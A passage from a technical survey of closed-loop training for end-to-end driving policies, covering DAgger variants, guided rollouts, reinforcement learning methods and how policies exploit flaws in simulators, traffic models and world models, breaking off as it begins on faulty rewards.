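| RoG-DAgger without the moments before takeover | 88.1 | 68.0% |
| Full RoG-DAgger | 90.3 | 73.5% |

Ordinary DAgger hardly changed the success rate. The full method raised it by 7 percentage points, even though its modified expert completes only 82 per cent of routes, compared with 92 per cent for PDM-Lite. Zhong and colleagues caution that the two versions also differ in when the expert takes over, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the expert's plans. Still, the expert with the best driving record may not be the best one to train a model with.

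The gains were larger on harder tests. On routes about ten times as long, the driving score doubled from the published SimLingo's 22 to 44, and in unfamiliar scenarios the success rate rose from SimLingo's 55 per cent to 66 per cent. But the training also made the policy more hesitant near oddly placed construction objects, where its combined score fell by 6 points. When a wall blocked the road, a situation it had never encountered, it succeeded in only 20 per cent of runs. The short simulations used to check the expert's plans also don't model other vehicles' reactions, so some plans that pass might fail in real traffic.

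### Holding the policy near a human recording

An expert that can supply the right action at any moment is hard to obtain outside a simulator like CARLA. A human can't label hundreds of thousands of simulated positions, and there may be no planner good enough to label them in a scene rebuilt from a real drive. Guided rollouts instead use the recording of what the human driver did in that scene.

Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025), in *RoaD*, describe an earlier method of this kind, CAT-K, short for "closest among top-K". Its developers built it to simulate traffic, with a policy that chooses each small movement from a fixed list. At every step, CAT-K carries out whichever of the policy's $K$ most likely movements ends closest to the human's next position. The training target is the movement on the whole list that ends closest to that position. The policy thus learns to return to the human's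 path from the states it reaches, and choosing the closest of the $K$ movements keeps it from straying so far that the path no longer makes sense as a target.

Most policies that drive from camera images output a continuous path instead of choosing from a list, and the controller follows it with some delay and noise, so nobody can calculate which output would have put the car back on the human's line. RoaD, which stands for "rollouts as demonstrations", does without that calculation. At each step it draws a set $\Xi_t$ of 64 plans from the policy and drives the one closest to the human's onward path $s^E$:

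$$a_t=\arg\min_{a\,\in\,\Xi_t} d\big(a,\ s^{E}_{t:T}\big).$$

The distance $d$ compares the positions of the car's corners over the next two seconds. If even the best plan is more than 3 metres away, RoaD blends it gradually into the human's path. It then stores the whole drive as if it were a demonstration and trains the policy to copy it. On the street with the kerb, most of the policy's 64 plans might bend slightly to the right and a few might go straight. RoaD uses the human recording only to choose among these plans, so it drives a straight one, and training then makes straight plans more likely.

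Garcia-Cobo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, started from a policy trained on 20,000 hours of human driving in 25 countries. They generated three 20-second drives in each of 8,251 reconstructed scenes and tested on 920 other scenes in AlpaSim. They defined an "incident" as a collision or a departure from the area between the lane markings, a strict definition of leaving the road.

| Training | Average distance between incidents | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
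|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 444 m | 5.3% |
| More training on real recordings | 422 m | 6.3% |
| Training on the human drives, re-rendered in the simulator | 499 m | 4.6% |
| RoaD without guidance | 485 m | 5.8% |
| RoaD | 630 m | 2.4% |

This is among the clearest evidence for closing the loop, because the two middle controls show that the policy didn't improve merely because it trained for longer or got used to the look of the simulator. In the row without guidance, the policy trained on its own unselected driving and collided slightly more often than before, so its own driving was useful only after being filtered using the human recording.

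When the researchers generated new drives with the improved policy and trained again, the distance between incidents rose to 661 m, but the collision rate went back up from 2.4 to 4.2 per cent. Training on the first set of drives for 10,000 steps instead of 4,200 had almost the same effect on collisions. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues think the longer training did harm because they hadn't mixed in the original data. A later section discusses what happens over many such rounds.

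Guidance is limited by its assumption, which the researchers acknowledge, that the human's path remains good driving after small deviations. Suppose the human passed a parked van just before an oncoming car arrived, and the policy reaches the van two seconds later. The plan closest to the human's still goes round the van, now into the path of the oncoming car, because the distance $d$ doesn't take that car into account. Gao and colleagues met this problem when direct imitation of the human recordings in the closed-loop training scenes lowered their score by 0.071. They ended up using only the human's sideways position in the lane from each recording.

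Guided drives also stay near the recording by design, so they contain few large errors. A policy trained on them gets far more training in correcting a half-metre drift than in recovering from a serious error.

### Gradients that run back through the drive

Yadav and colleagues used no guidance. Their model forecasts the next six seconds of a car's path. During training, the car follows the first part of the forecast, the model forecasts again from the car's new position, and the loss compares the new forecast with the path the human took. When the model made a new forecast every half second on nuScenes, a data set of recorded drives, this training lowered the collision rate from 3.95 to 3.08 per cent and the off-road rate from 5.65 to 1.86 per cent. When it made only a single six-second forecast, it did about as well as the model trained on recordings alone, so the training had helped specifically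 with accumulated error.

The human's path worked as a target here but not for Gao and colleagues, possibly because these forecasts cover only six seconds. In that time, a car can't get far ahead of or behind the human's schedule. The forecasts also have no route to follow, which makes the task easier than driving to a destination.

The more surprising result concerns how the training calculates its update. Take two forecasts, one from the recorded state and one from the state $s_1$ to which the first forecast led. The total loss is

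$$L(\theta)=\ell_0(\theta)+\ell_1\big(\theta,\ s_1(\theta)\big),$$

and by the chain rule its gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights, is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial \ell_0}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial \ell_1}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial \ell_1}{\partial s_1}\,\frac{d s_1}{d\theta}.$$

The middle term improves the second forecast given the state the car is in. The last term changes the *first* forecast so that the car ends up in a state where the second is easier. Several earlier systems include this last term by making the simulator differentiable, so the computer can calculate how a small change in an action alters the next state. Including the term seems right, since it is part of the true gradient.

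Yadav and colleagues found that including the last term made their models worse at replanning intervals they hadn't trained with. They trained models with a new forecast every 1.5, 2 or 3 seconds and tested each at intervals from half a second to six seconds. With the term included, each model had its lowest collision rate at the interval it had trained with. Without the term, the models kept their advantage at shorter intervals. A real car replans many times a second, and training at that rate takes a lot of computation, so a model that works only at its training interval is of little use.

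Their explanation is that the last term offers a shortcut. The model learns to adjust the earlier forecast so that the car is somewhere convenient when the next forecast is due, instead of learning to recover from a drift. They call this regretting a mistake rather than rectifying it. If the next forecast comes sooner, the car is at another point along the path and the adjustment no longer helps. The explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis, because the experiment shows the dependence on the interval and not its cause.

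### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning needs only a reward, not an expert or a human path. An action's *advantage*, $A$, is how much better its result is than expected, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the total reward that a state usually leads to, and calculates the advantage from that. It then limits how far a single batch of driving can change the policy. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that did the driving. PPO maximises the average of

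$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ within the stated range. With $c = 0.2$, a successful action brings no further gain once it has become 20 per cent more likely. One lucky drive therefore can't take over the policy.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came from work on language models, does without the second network and instead compares several actions from the same state. Suppose four plans for the street with the kerb score 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.7 and their standard deviation 0.3, so their advantages are 1, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67, and training moves probability from the last plan to the others. If all four plans get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. This happens whenever the reward does not depend on what differs between the plans, such as their distance from the kerb.

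However, the car can drive only one of the four plans, so a program has to estimate how the others would have turned out, usually by playing them forward for a few seconds with simplified traffic. Developers therefore have to choose between two imperfect signals. Driving in the simulator shows the actual consequences of a plan, but turns, yields and near-collision recoveries are rare in it, so the training method in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) prioritizes the experience the model can learn the most from. Estimated outcomes are available for every plan at every moment, but they are wrong when other drivers would have reacted.

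Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, combine the two. Let $\Phi$ be the estimated advantage of a plan. The real advantage is then, by definition,

$$A = \Phi + (A-\Phi).$$

CRAFT uses the estimate $\Phi$, calculated as in GRPO, for every state the policy visits. It approximates the correction in brackets from collisions and traffic violations during the policy's own driving, which are the events the estimate is most likely to get wrong. This can help even if the estimate is inaccurate. Chen and colleagues prove that the correction varies less than the full advantage, and is therefore easier to learn, as long as the estimate correlates strongly enough with the real advantage. A further term keeps the policy close to a slowly changing copy of itself, which starts as the original model.

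They tested the method on three policies of different designs, with the same type of reward for each algorithm. Bench2Drive has 220 routes, and their success rates convert to these numbers of completed routes:

| Policy | Before | PPO | GRPO | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 118 | 117 | 123 | 124 |
| MindDrive | 89 | 94 | 95 | 102 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 100 | 108 | 106 | 111 |

CRAFT comes first each time and improves every policy, by 6 to 13 routes. It leads the best alternative in the table by only one route for HiP-AD and three for SparseDriveV2, so the ranking of the algorithms is less certain than the benefit of training. For SparseDriveV2, the estimated outcomes raised the driving score from 66.4 to 68.4, and the correction from real events raised it to 71.1. These scores aren't comparable with those for RoG-DAgger, because Chen and colleagues modified the benchmark's protocol.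 Before fine-tuning, HiP-AD scores 73.5 here and 86.8 in Zhong and colleagues' table.

One example from Chen and colleagues shows the effect of rare feedback most clearly. A pedestrian crosses while the car is turning left, and the original SparseDriveV2 puts most of its probability on accelerating through the turn. PPO barely changes this. GRPO moves some probability to braking, but accelerating remains the most likely choice. Braking becomes the most likely choice only with CRAFT. With more training scenarios, PPO's gains levelled off and GRPO's performance declined, which Chen and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated outcomes. Gains were also smaller when the test scenarios differed from the training scenarios. SparseDriveV2 gained less than one point on Bench2Drive after training on a different set of CARLA scenarios.

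Reinforcement learning on camera images takes a lot of computation because the simulator has to render every view. NVIDIA's AlpaGym, an open tool that the company presented in a 2026 technical blog post, made this training available to teams without their own simulator. It uses reinforcement learning to train policies that drive from camera images in reconstructed street scenes. Gao and colleagues place it among the methods that need many rollouts, so teams that use it still need a lot of computing power.

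### A teacher that practises and a student that copies

One way to avoid the rendering is to have a different model do the practice. In *DriveZero* (2026), a team at Xiaomi EV first trained a small teacher that takes in the positions of vehicles, the map and the traffic lights as numbers instead of images, which makes simulation very fast. The team turned 922,703 recorded scenes into interactive ones, in which other vehicles either follow a simple car-following rule or replay their recorded movements. The teacher drove in 196,608 of them at a time on 96 graphics cards and learned by PPO from a random start, without copying any human. Training took about 21 hours. If every update used a full set of drives, the teacher completed some 52 billion steps, or about 330 years of driving. A fleet of test cars could not supply that much trial and error, and much of it would have ended in crashes.

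On nuPlan, the teacher scored 95.2, 90.0 and 94.5 on three sets of scenes in which traffic replays its recorded movements. A replay of the human's drive scored 93.5, 86.0 and 94.0. The teacher's lead is much larger when traffic reacts, but a replay is again not a fair test of a human driver in those scenes.

The camera-based student then learned by copying the teacher. For each of about 100,000 recorded scenes, the teacher drove on from the recorded position, and its path replaced the human's as the target. The developers could also give the teacher a different destination in the same scene and get another valid path. That should help with WA-JEPA's fault of ignoring its turn command.

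The student never drives during training. Its targets come from an expert that practised in closed loop, but its camera views come from human drives, so the data contain none of the positions that the student's own errors would produce. The student therefore still faces the covariate shift of open-loop training, although it learns from a better expert.

It nevertheless matched the human driver's score of 94.8 on the first version of NAVSIM, and reached 95.3 with 237,000 simulated scenes added. It does better than the human on progress (92.5 against 87.5) but slightly worse at avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It chooses among 64 candidate paths using a scorer that the developers trained on the benchmark's own formula, and NAVSIM scores have proved to be poor predictors of closed-loop driving.

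The closed-loop test on HUGSIM is more informative, since the team did no training there. *DriveZero* reports a score of 46.6 out of 100. The adapted openpilot model, which also had no training on HUGSIM, rose from 18.2 to 46.0. WA-JEPA, which had no closed-loop training, scored 46.1 in Gao and colleagues' tests, where a single evaluation is uncertain by about 3 points. The three are therefore level on HUGSIM, although WA-JEPA failed more than half of the AlpaSim scenes on which the adapted openpilot model scored 0.907. Closed-loop training has produced large gains over the same model without it, most clearly in the simulator used for training. The gains carry over to other simulators to varying degrees, and none of these experiments measured them on a road.

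## What does a model learn from a simulator's mistakes?

A policy trained in a simulator learns what works in the simulator. Suppose the kerb at one corner of a simulated street doesn't register contact. A policy that cuts the corner arrives sooner and loses no reward, so training makes it cut the corner more often. On the real street, the same plan puts a wheel over the kerb. Researchers call this *model exploitation*, where the "model" is the simulator. The policy's score in simulation rises because of behaviour that makes its real driving worse. The reward in this example is sound, since it penalises contact with the kerb. The next section covers the separate problem of errors in the reward.

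### Why optimisation favours errors

Choosing the best of many candidates is enough to produce the effect. Suppose 100 policies drive equally well and each would score 70 on the road. The simulator adds an independent random error to each score, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winner scores about 80 in the simulator even though it drives no better than the others. With 10,000 candidates, the highest error averages nearly 3.9 standard deviations, or about 15 points.

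A wider search therefore makes the winning score less trustworthy, but the search is still useful. If the policies' real quality also varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest-scoring of 100 policies scores about 14 points above the average, and on average half of that lead reflects a real difference in quality.

Training adjusts one policy step by step instead of choosing from a list of policies, and a simulator's errors usually repeat from run to run. For example, if the simulator fails to register contact with a kerb, it does so every time. Running more simulated drives averages out random variation but not these repeated errors, so a policy that benefits from one keeps benefiting.

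How far can a simulated score be from the truth? The standard answer is the simulation lemma, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. Let each step of a drive earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let each later step count for less by a factor $\gamma$. The total then behaves like a sum over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, called the effective horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten plans a second. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap, over all situations and actions, between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world give to any set of next situations. Write $J(\pi)$ for the policy's expected total reward (not its cost, as before) on the road and $\hat J(\pi)$ for the same in the simulator. Then

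$$\big|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The reasoning resembles that behind the quadratic bound for copied driving. At each step the simulated drive departs from the real one with probability at most $\delta$, and everything after the departure may be wrong. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the number of chances to depart, and the other from the reward at stake afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the simulated score can be off by up to 9.9 out of a maximum of 100. If a developer picks the policy with the best simulated score, its score on the road can be lower than the best policy's by up to twice that amount, because the simulated score may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one.

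The lemma limits the size of the error, but a small error can still reverse the order of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a simulator as exploitable if one policy does better than another in the simulator but worse on the road. Its main theorem is that if the set of allowed policies is rich enough, such a pair exists unless the simulator ranks every policy exactly as the real world does or all policies earn the same.

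"Rich enough" means that the set contains at least one policy and every policy that can be made from it by sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. The proof is based on the directions in which a policy can change. If some small change raises the simulated score and lowers the real one, the policies before and after the change are the required pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two scores must rank all policies the same way. Limiting the choice to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem.

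The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, with every situation reachable. Camera images and continuous steering fall outside it, and the paper leaves that extension to later work. The theorem also establishes only that a reversed pair exists. Training may never reach it, and the difference may be too small to matter. For that reason the paper goes on to ask when a simulator can't reverse two policies by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ on both sides. It can't as long as the effective horizon is at most

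$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.001$ and a tolerance of one step's full reward ($\varepsilon = 1$), the safe horizon is about 33 steps, or 3.3 seconds. The horizon is roughly $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, so doubling it requires a simulator four times as accurate.

Developers can't simply calculate this margin for a camera-based simulator. Two images of the same street almost never match pixel for pixel, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the guaranteed horizon shrinks to about two steps. The formula counts every pixel difference, but most are irrelevant to driving, and only the ones the policy uses matter.

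### Image flaws that gave away the right action

The clearest case in driving comes from comma.ai, which makes openpilot. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained its steering policy in two simulators built from recorded drives.

The first simulator works by reprojection. A program estimates the distance to every point in a recorded image and redraws those points as the camera would see them from a new position, filling in whatever was hidden before. The result has visible flaws because the distance estimates are noisy and the filled-in patches are guesses. At night, lights and reflections also look wrong because the method ignores how their appearance changes with viewing angle. These flaws grow with distance from the recorded position, so the company typically keeps the simulated car within 4 metres of it.

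The artefacts also depend on the direction of the shift. When the simulated car is 30 cm to the right of the human's line, near the kerb, the correct action is to steer left. The image shows a nearer kerb, but it also contains the flaws typical of a 30 cm shift to the right, which predict the correct action just as well. Goff and colleagues report that the policy exploited this correlation, which they call cheating or shortcut learning. A real camera doesn't produce these flaws, so a policy that depends on them has no cue to steer back on a real street, even though it recovered every time in training. This is another case of causal confusion, like the copied brake signal.

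Their remedy was to restrict what the policy can learn from an image. It consists of two networks. The first turns images into a set of numbers, called features, and the second turns two seconds of features into a steering decision. During training, the developers added random noise to the features, which limits the information they can carry. A feature with signal-to-noise ratio SNR carries at most

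$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR})$$

bits. If the noise is as strong as the signal, that is half a bit, so 1,400 such features would carry 700 bits. The developers set the total at roughly 700 bits.

Limiting the amount of information doesn't by itself determine which information is kept. The car's displacement to the nearest 10 cm, within 4 metres on either side, takes about 6 bits, so 700 bits could hold the shortcut a hundred times over. The remedy presumably works because the first network is trained to predict lane lines, road edges, the car in front and the path ahead, so when space is short it keeps information about these rather than faint image flaws. Goff and colleagues don't report a version without the limit, so their results can't show how much it contributed. They also don't report how badly the policy drove while it was using the shortcut.

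The second simulator is a world model that generates the next image from the previous two seconds and the car's new position. It has 500 million parameters and was trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings. It also receives one second of the real recording from a few seconds later, so the generated street develops towards what really happened. In one example, a generated traffic light turns green in time to match the later part of the recording. A version of the same model supplies the training targets. Because it also receives the later part of the recording, it can plan a path to where the human ended up from wherever the policy has put the car. Without that input, it did not steer back from bad positions.

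The researchers compared policies from both simulators with one trained on recordings alone, testing them in a third simulator, MetaDrive, which has computer-game graphics. In 24 scenarios the car started slightly off its line and had to settle into a normal lane position, and in 20 it had to complete a lane change.

| | Recordings alone | Reprojection | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-position tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
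| Lane changes completed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average path error on held-out recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy trained on recordings alone had the lowest open-loop error but failed most of the lane tests, so the open-loop score was misleading here too. The lane tests also give some indirect evidence about the shortcut. MetaDrive's images contain no reprojection artefacts, so a policy that needed them to steer back should have failed there. But the tests cover only steering, and only from small offsets.

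The company then released both closed-loop policies to openpilot users and collected about two months of data from a group of 500. The policy from the reprojection simulator steered for 48.1 per cent of the distance over 47,047 trips, and the one from the world model for 52.5 per cent over 40,026 trips. These figures show that people were willing to use the policies on real roads, which is evidence few closed-loop studies have. No users drove with the policy trained on recordings alone, so the figures don't show that closed-loop training was the reason. Drivers may also switch the system on more often on long motorway trips. Goff and colleagues report neither crashes nor how often drivers had to correct the steering, and a conventional cruise control handled speed and braking. The field data therefore don't show whether either policy kept some of its simulator's errors.

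### Views that no camera recorded

Reprojection is an old technique, and newer simulators reconstruct the street in three dimensions. HUGSIM, one of the simulators in the tests of right-angle turns, uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs fitted to the recorded images. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked HUGSIM's images by giving three policies real and rendered views from the same recorded positions. The policies' plans were about as close to the human's path with rendered views as with real ones.

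This shows that the reconstruction is faithful where a camera went. A policy in training goes elsewhere, and there the reconstruction has to extrapolate from views along a single line of travel. Lin and colleagues rely on the rendering only while the policy stays close to the recorded drives. No camera recorded the same street at the same moment from 2 metres to the left, so the error is hardest to measure where developers most need the simulator.

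A reconstruction can have errors in shape as well as in image quality. Lin and colleagues note that HUGSIM gets the outlines of vehicles slightly wrong and so records some false collisions. A policy trained on these would learn to keep too far away from parked cars. That is safer than what it would learn from the missing kerb, but it could leave the policy stuck in a narrow street.

### Traffic that doesn't react

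When a simulator misrepresents how other road users behave, a policy can learn the opposite of what it should. In many simulators, the other cars replay their recorded movements. If the policy brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind doesn't react and hits it. The simulator records a collision, and training makes the policy less likely to brake early.

*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) shows that letting a learned model drive the other cars can fail in the same way. In one example, TrafficBots V1.5, a traffic model that learns to move every vehicle in a scene, controls all the cars, and the policy's car passes through a junction without slowing and nothing goes wrong. The researchers then made that one car stop as the light turned yellow, as the human driver had done. The simulated car behind didn't react and drove into it. A policy trained in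 this traffic would learn not to stop at junctions.

They attribute the problem to the model controlling every vehicle during training, not to a lack of crash data. The model can keep two cars apart by moving either of them, and it never has to deal with a car it doesn't control, such as one driven by a policy under training.

The researchers measured how common the problem is on 4,393 scenarios from Waymo's public motion data. They scored the realism of the simulated traffic in each scenario twice, once with the model controlling everything and once with the policy's car replaying the human drive. They counted a scenario as disturbed if the score was more than 0.05 lower with the replay, a threshold equal to the gap between TrafficBots and the leading entry in Waymo's public traffic-simulation contest. Since the replayed drive is what happened, a good traffic model should stay realistic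 around it.

| Traffic model | Realism score | Scenarios disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP has a better realism score than TrafficBots but is disturbed twice as often, so the usual score is a poor guide to whether a traffic model is suitable for training. For TrafficBots, the disturbed share rises to 24.8 per cent when the measurement also includes all the road users that affect the policy's car.

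Schofield and colleagues propose a simple remedy called control dropout. While the traffic model trains, each vehicle has a 10 per cent chance of following its recorded path instead of the model's prediction, so the model has to learn to drive among cars it doesn't control. Control dropout cut the share of disturbed scenarios by more than half and hardly changed the realism score.

SMART was barely disturbed, which the researchers attribute to open-loop training. It learns from recorded traffic throughout, so it never comes to depend on controlling every agent. Closed-loop training is usually recommended because it makes a driving policy robust to its own errors, but in a traffic model it can create a dependence on the model's own cooperative traffic. The three models compared have different designs, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training method is responsible, but the control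 dropout result supports the same explanation and comes from a single model.

The researchers didn't train a driving policy in either version of the traffic, so the study doesn't show what a policy learns from the simulator's mistakes, which is the main question here. They expect that policies penalised for those mistakes might also become overcautious and avoid busy situations. Another way to get traffic that reacts is to have copies of the policy drive all the cars, which a later section covers.

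### Crashes that the world model has hardly seen

A world model learns from recordings what follows an action, and most recordings show competent drivers. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) found in *ReSim* that world models trained on such data tend to produce safe futures even for dangerous actions. If the policy steers towards the verge, the generated video may show the car carrying on along the road, so the policy can't learn what happens when it leaves the road.

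comma.ai's world model had a mild form of the same fault. When Goff and colleagues commanded a sideways shift of half a metre, the generated images showed the car shifting by less than that.

Developers can't crash thousands of real cars to collect the missing data, so Yang and colleagues used crashes simulated in CARLA. They added 88,000 short CARLA clips to about 4 million clips from online driving videos and 85,000 from NAVSIM's recordings. In about half of the CARLA clips, a competent planner drives throughout. In the other half, it drives for one second before a script takes over for four seconds, turning at random, forcing lane changes, or disabling the brakes and accelerating into the car ahead. The world model is meant to learn the appearance of real streets from the recordings and the consequences of bad driving from CARLA.

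*ReSim* measures how far the motion in generated video departs from the requested motion, using 540 real clips from a data set the model hadn't trained on. Even real video scores 0.58, because the program that estimates the motion is imperfect. An earlier world model, Vista, scored 1.89, while *ReSim* scored 1.18 without the CARLA clips and 0.86 in its full version. These requests were all for ordinary human driving. No real video exists to compare with for dangerous actions, so 15 people judged the results, and they preferred the full version both for realism and for how closely it followed the requested path.

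A third test comes closer to training. The researchers took 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two policies failed and the other succeeded. The world model generated a video of each plan's outcome, and a second network scored the videos. Choosing the plan with the better video gave a score of 74.1, compared with 69.7 without the CARLA clips and 94.2 for a perfect choice. Averaging the two plans gave 66.8, and choosing by Vista's own reward estimate gave only 59.2. The added crashes helped, but the model was still far from reliably telling good plans from bad ones.

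Yang and colleagues also show failures that persist, including one in which the car passes through a parapet. A policy trained in this world model and rewarded for progress could learn to exploit that flaw, though they have not yet trained one this way. Generating four seconds of video took two minutes on one graphics card, so the many rollouts that reinforcement learning needs would take a great deal of computing time.

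A world model can predict too many crashes even when crashes are rare in its training data. In *Dreamer-SAC*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on a policy's driving in MetaDrive and compared the model's predicted rewards with the actual ones. The model predicted ordinary driving well but gave too much probability to large penalties, so it overestimated the number of crashes. A policy trained on such predictions may drive too cautiously. Whether a model predicts too many or too few crashes seems to depend on its data and design, so developers have to measure the error in each case.

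### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to keep generated drives short and mix them with real ones. Li and colleagues tested this, although their "real" data came from the MetaDrive simulator. Their method starts from a recorded situation, uses the world model to generate the next $H$ decisions, and trains the policy on recorded and generated steps together. Over five decisions, the average error in the predicted reward rose from 0.86 to 3.70.

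| Generated decisions, $H$ | Average return with recorded data | Average return without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.6 | not applicable |
| 1 | 226.2 | 167.3 |
| 5 | 371.4 | 347.5 |
| 20 | 285.6 | not reported |

The return rose and then fell, as the theory of the safe horizon suggests. The training algorithm's estimate of future reward was highest at $H = 20$, but the actual return was 23 per cent lower than at $H = 5$. A growing gap between expected and achieved reward is a sign of model exploitation, and developers can watch for it if they keep testing outside the world model.

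The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the length of the generated drives, because a larger $H$ also increases the share of training data that is generated (the ratio of recorded to generated steps is $1:H$). The zero at the left end is also misleading. That policy learned to stand still, but the same reinforcement-learning algorithm reached 134.5 without any world model, so the failure has more to do with the design of the combined system than with the lack of generated data.

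Li and colleagues suspect that DreamerV3, an earlier method that trains only on generated drives, exploits errors in its world model. On longer roads, DreamerV3 drove at 39.7 km/h with 2.88 collisions per kilometre, while their policy drove at 25.5 km/h with 1.56. Fast, aggressive driving would be consistent with a world model that underestimates danger. But when their policy trained without recorded data, it still reached 347.5, nearly twice DreamerV3's 189.2, so other differences between the algorithms probably explain much of the gap. All of these policies crashed far too often for use on real roads.

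When the simulator is a reconstructed street, it makes more sense to limit how far the car strays from the recorded path than how long it drives. A reconstruction renders each view afresh, so its errors depend mainly on the car's distance from that path, whereas a world model builds each image on its previous ones and accumulates errors with every step. Lin and colleagues used a distance limit in Model-Based Policy Adaptation (MPA). They let an existing policy drive in HUGSIM with its plans randomly rotated by up to 10 degrees, shortened and disturbed, and stopped each drive once the car was too far from the recorded path or its reward fell too low. On the remaining data, they trained one network to correct the policy's plans and another to estimate the long-term reward of each corrected plan. The car then follows the plan with the highest estimate, whether on the road or, as here, in the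 simulator.

In 70 scenes from Boston that hadn't contributed to the generated data, the HUGSIM scores of three existing policies rose from 22.2 to 60.9, from 29.3 to 61.2, and from 41.9 to 57.0. Running the generated drives for more steps improved the results. That fits the idea that distance matters more than time in a reconstruction, though the researchers didn't design the experiment to test it.

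The gains are large, but HUGSIM produced both the training data and the test, and traffic in these scenes replays its recorded movements. If MPA taught the policies to benefit from HUGSIM's errors, that would also raise their scores on this test. The results depend heavily on staying near the recording. When the researchers chose plans by estimated reward alone, without the correcting network, the first policy still scored 60.9, but it scored only 43.2 once the estimate also left out distance from the recorded route. The paper's main experiments don't vary the cut-off distance itself, so they give no evidence that it prevents exploitation.

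A more selective remedy is to detect bad predictions and give them less weight. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, tried this on robot arms and not on cars. They generated videos from recorded actions, compared them with what the camera had really seen, and trained a network to predict the mismatch as a score $h$ from 0 to 1. During reinforcement learning in the world model, they replaced each reward $R$ by

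$$\hat R=(1-\alpha h)\,R,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly a suspected hallucination counts. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and a thoroughly implausible video ($h = 1$), an apparent success earns only 70 per cent of its reward.

On a real robot, the success rate over two tasks was 67.5 per cent before this training, 72.5 per cent after training with an earlier world-model method, and 80 per cent after training with the new one. Each rate comes from 40 trials, so the counts are 27, 29 and 32 successes, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. In simulation, the new method beat the earlier one by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and the best value of $\alpha$ differed from task to task.

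The formula would need changing before anyone used it for driving. It assumes that rewards are positive, as they are when a robot is rewarded only for completing a task. Driving rewards include large penalties for crashes, and multiplying a penalty by 0.7 makes a crash in an implausible prediction look less serious. A version for driving would need to penalize predictions for being implausible.

Developers also have to decide whether to keep the world model fixed. If they freeze it, its errors remain and the policy can adapt to them throughout training. If they update it with data from the current policy, it can learn what really happens in the situations the policy now reaches, which applies the idea of DAgger to the simulator. This requires real outcomes from those situations. Li and colleagues could update their world model after every decision because crashes in MetaDrive are only simulated,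 but on real roads the most useful corrections would come from the most dangerous drives.

None of these experiments compares the two options. Li and colleagues always refreshed. Chen and colleagues froze every world model in their comparison, including the one for the earlier method, which originally updated the policy and world model together. Their results therefore can't show whether updating them together works.

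### Claims of realism

Companies that train mainly in their own simulators have an interest in calling them realistic. Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, says its simulator is 99.7 per cent realistic. Waymo says it measures how closely its simulator matches real driving, but it hasn't published the measurements.

A single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what the company compared and where. Agreement on ordinary driving can be almost perfect while the simulator is wrong in the few situations that training favours. By the formula above, with the same tolerance as before, even a simulator that erred in only 0.3 per cent of steps would have a safe horizon of about 19 steps, or roughly two seconds, though Waabi's figure isn't the $\delta$ of the simulation lemma.

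Outsiders can check research simulators more easily than these. Waymo's public contest scores learned traffic against recorded drives on nine measures, including speed, distance to other objects and collisions. Every entrant takes the same test, but Waymo runs the contest, the contest doesn't examine Waymo's own simulator, and Schofield and colleagues found that traffic can score highly even when it fails to react. Another check is to test policies in several simulators. In the right-angle turns described earlier, policies generally did best in the simulator their developers had used, which suggests that part of what they had learned was specific to that simulator.

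The most direct check would be to run the same policy in the same situation on a test track and in the simulator, starting from positions that human drivers seldom reach, and compare what the car does. comma.ai had the policies, simulators and cars to do this, but the only road data it published were on how often people used the system.

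## What does a model learn from a faulty reward or critic?

Even a perfect simulator trains a bad driver if the reward is wrong. Suppose a policy earns 1 point for every metre it gains and loses 100 points for a crash. Squeezing past a slow van gains 10 metres and ends in a crash one time in twenty. On average the manoeuvre earns

$$10 - 0.05\times 100 = +5$$

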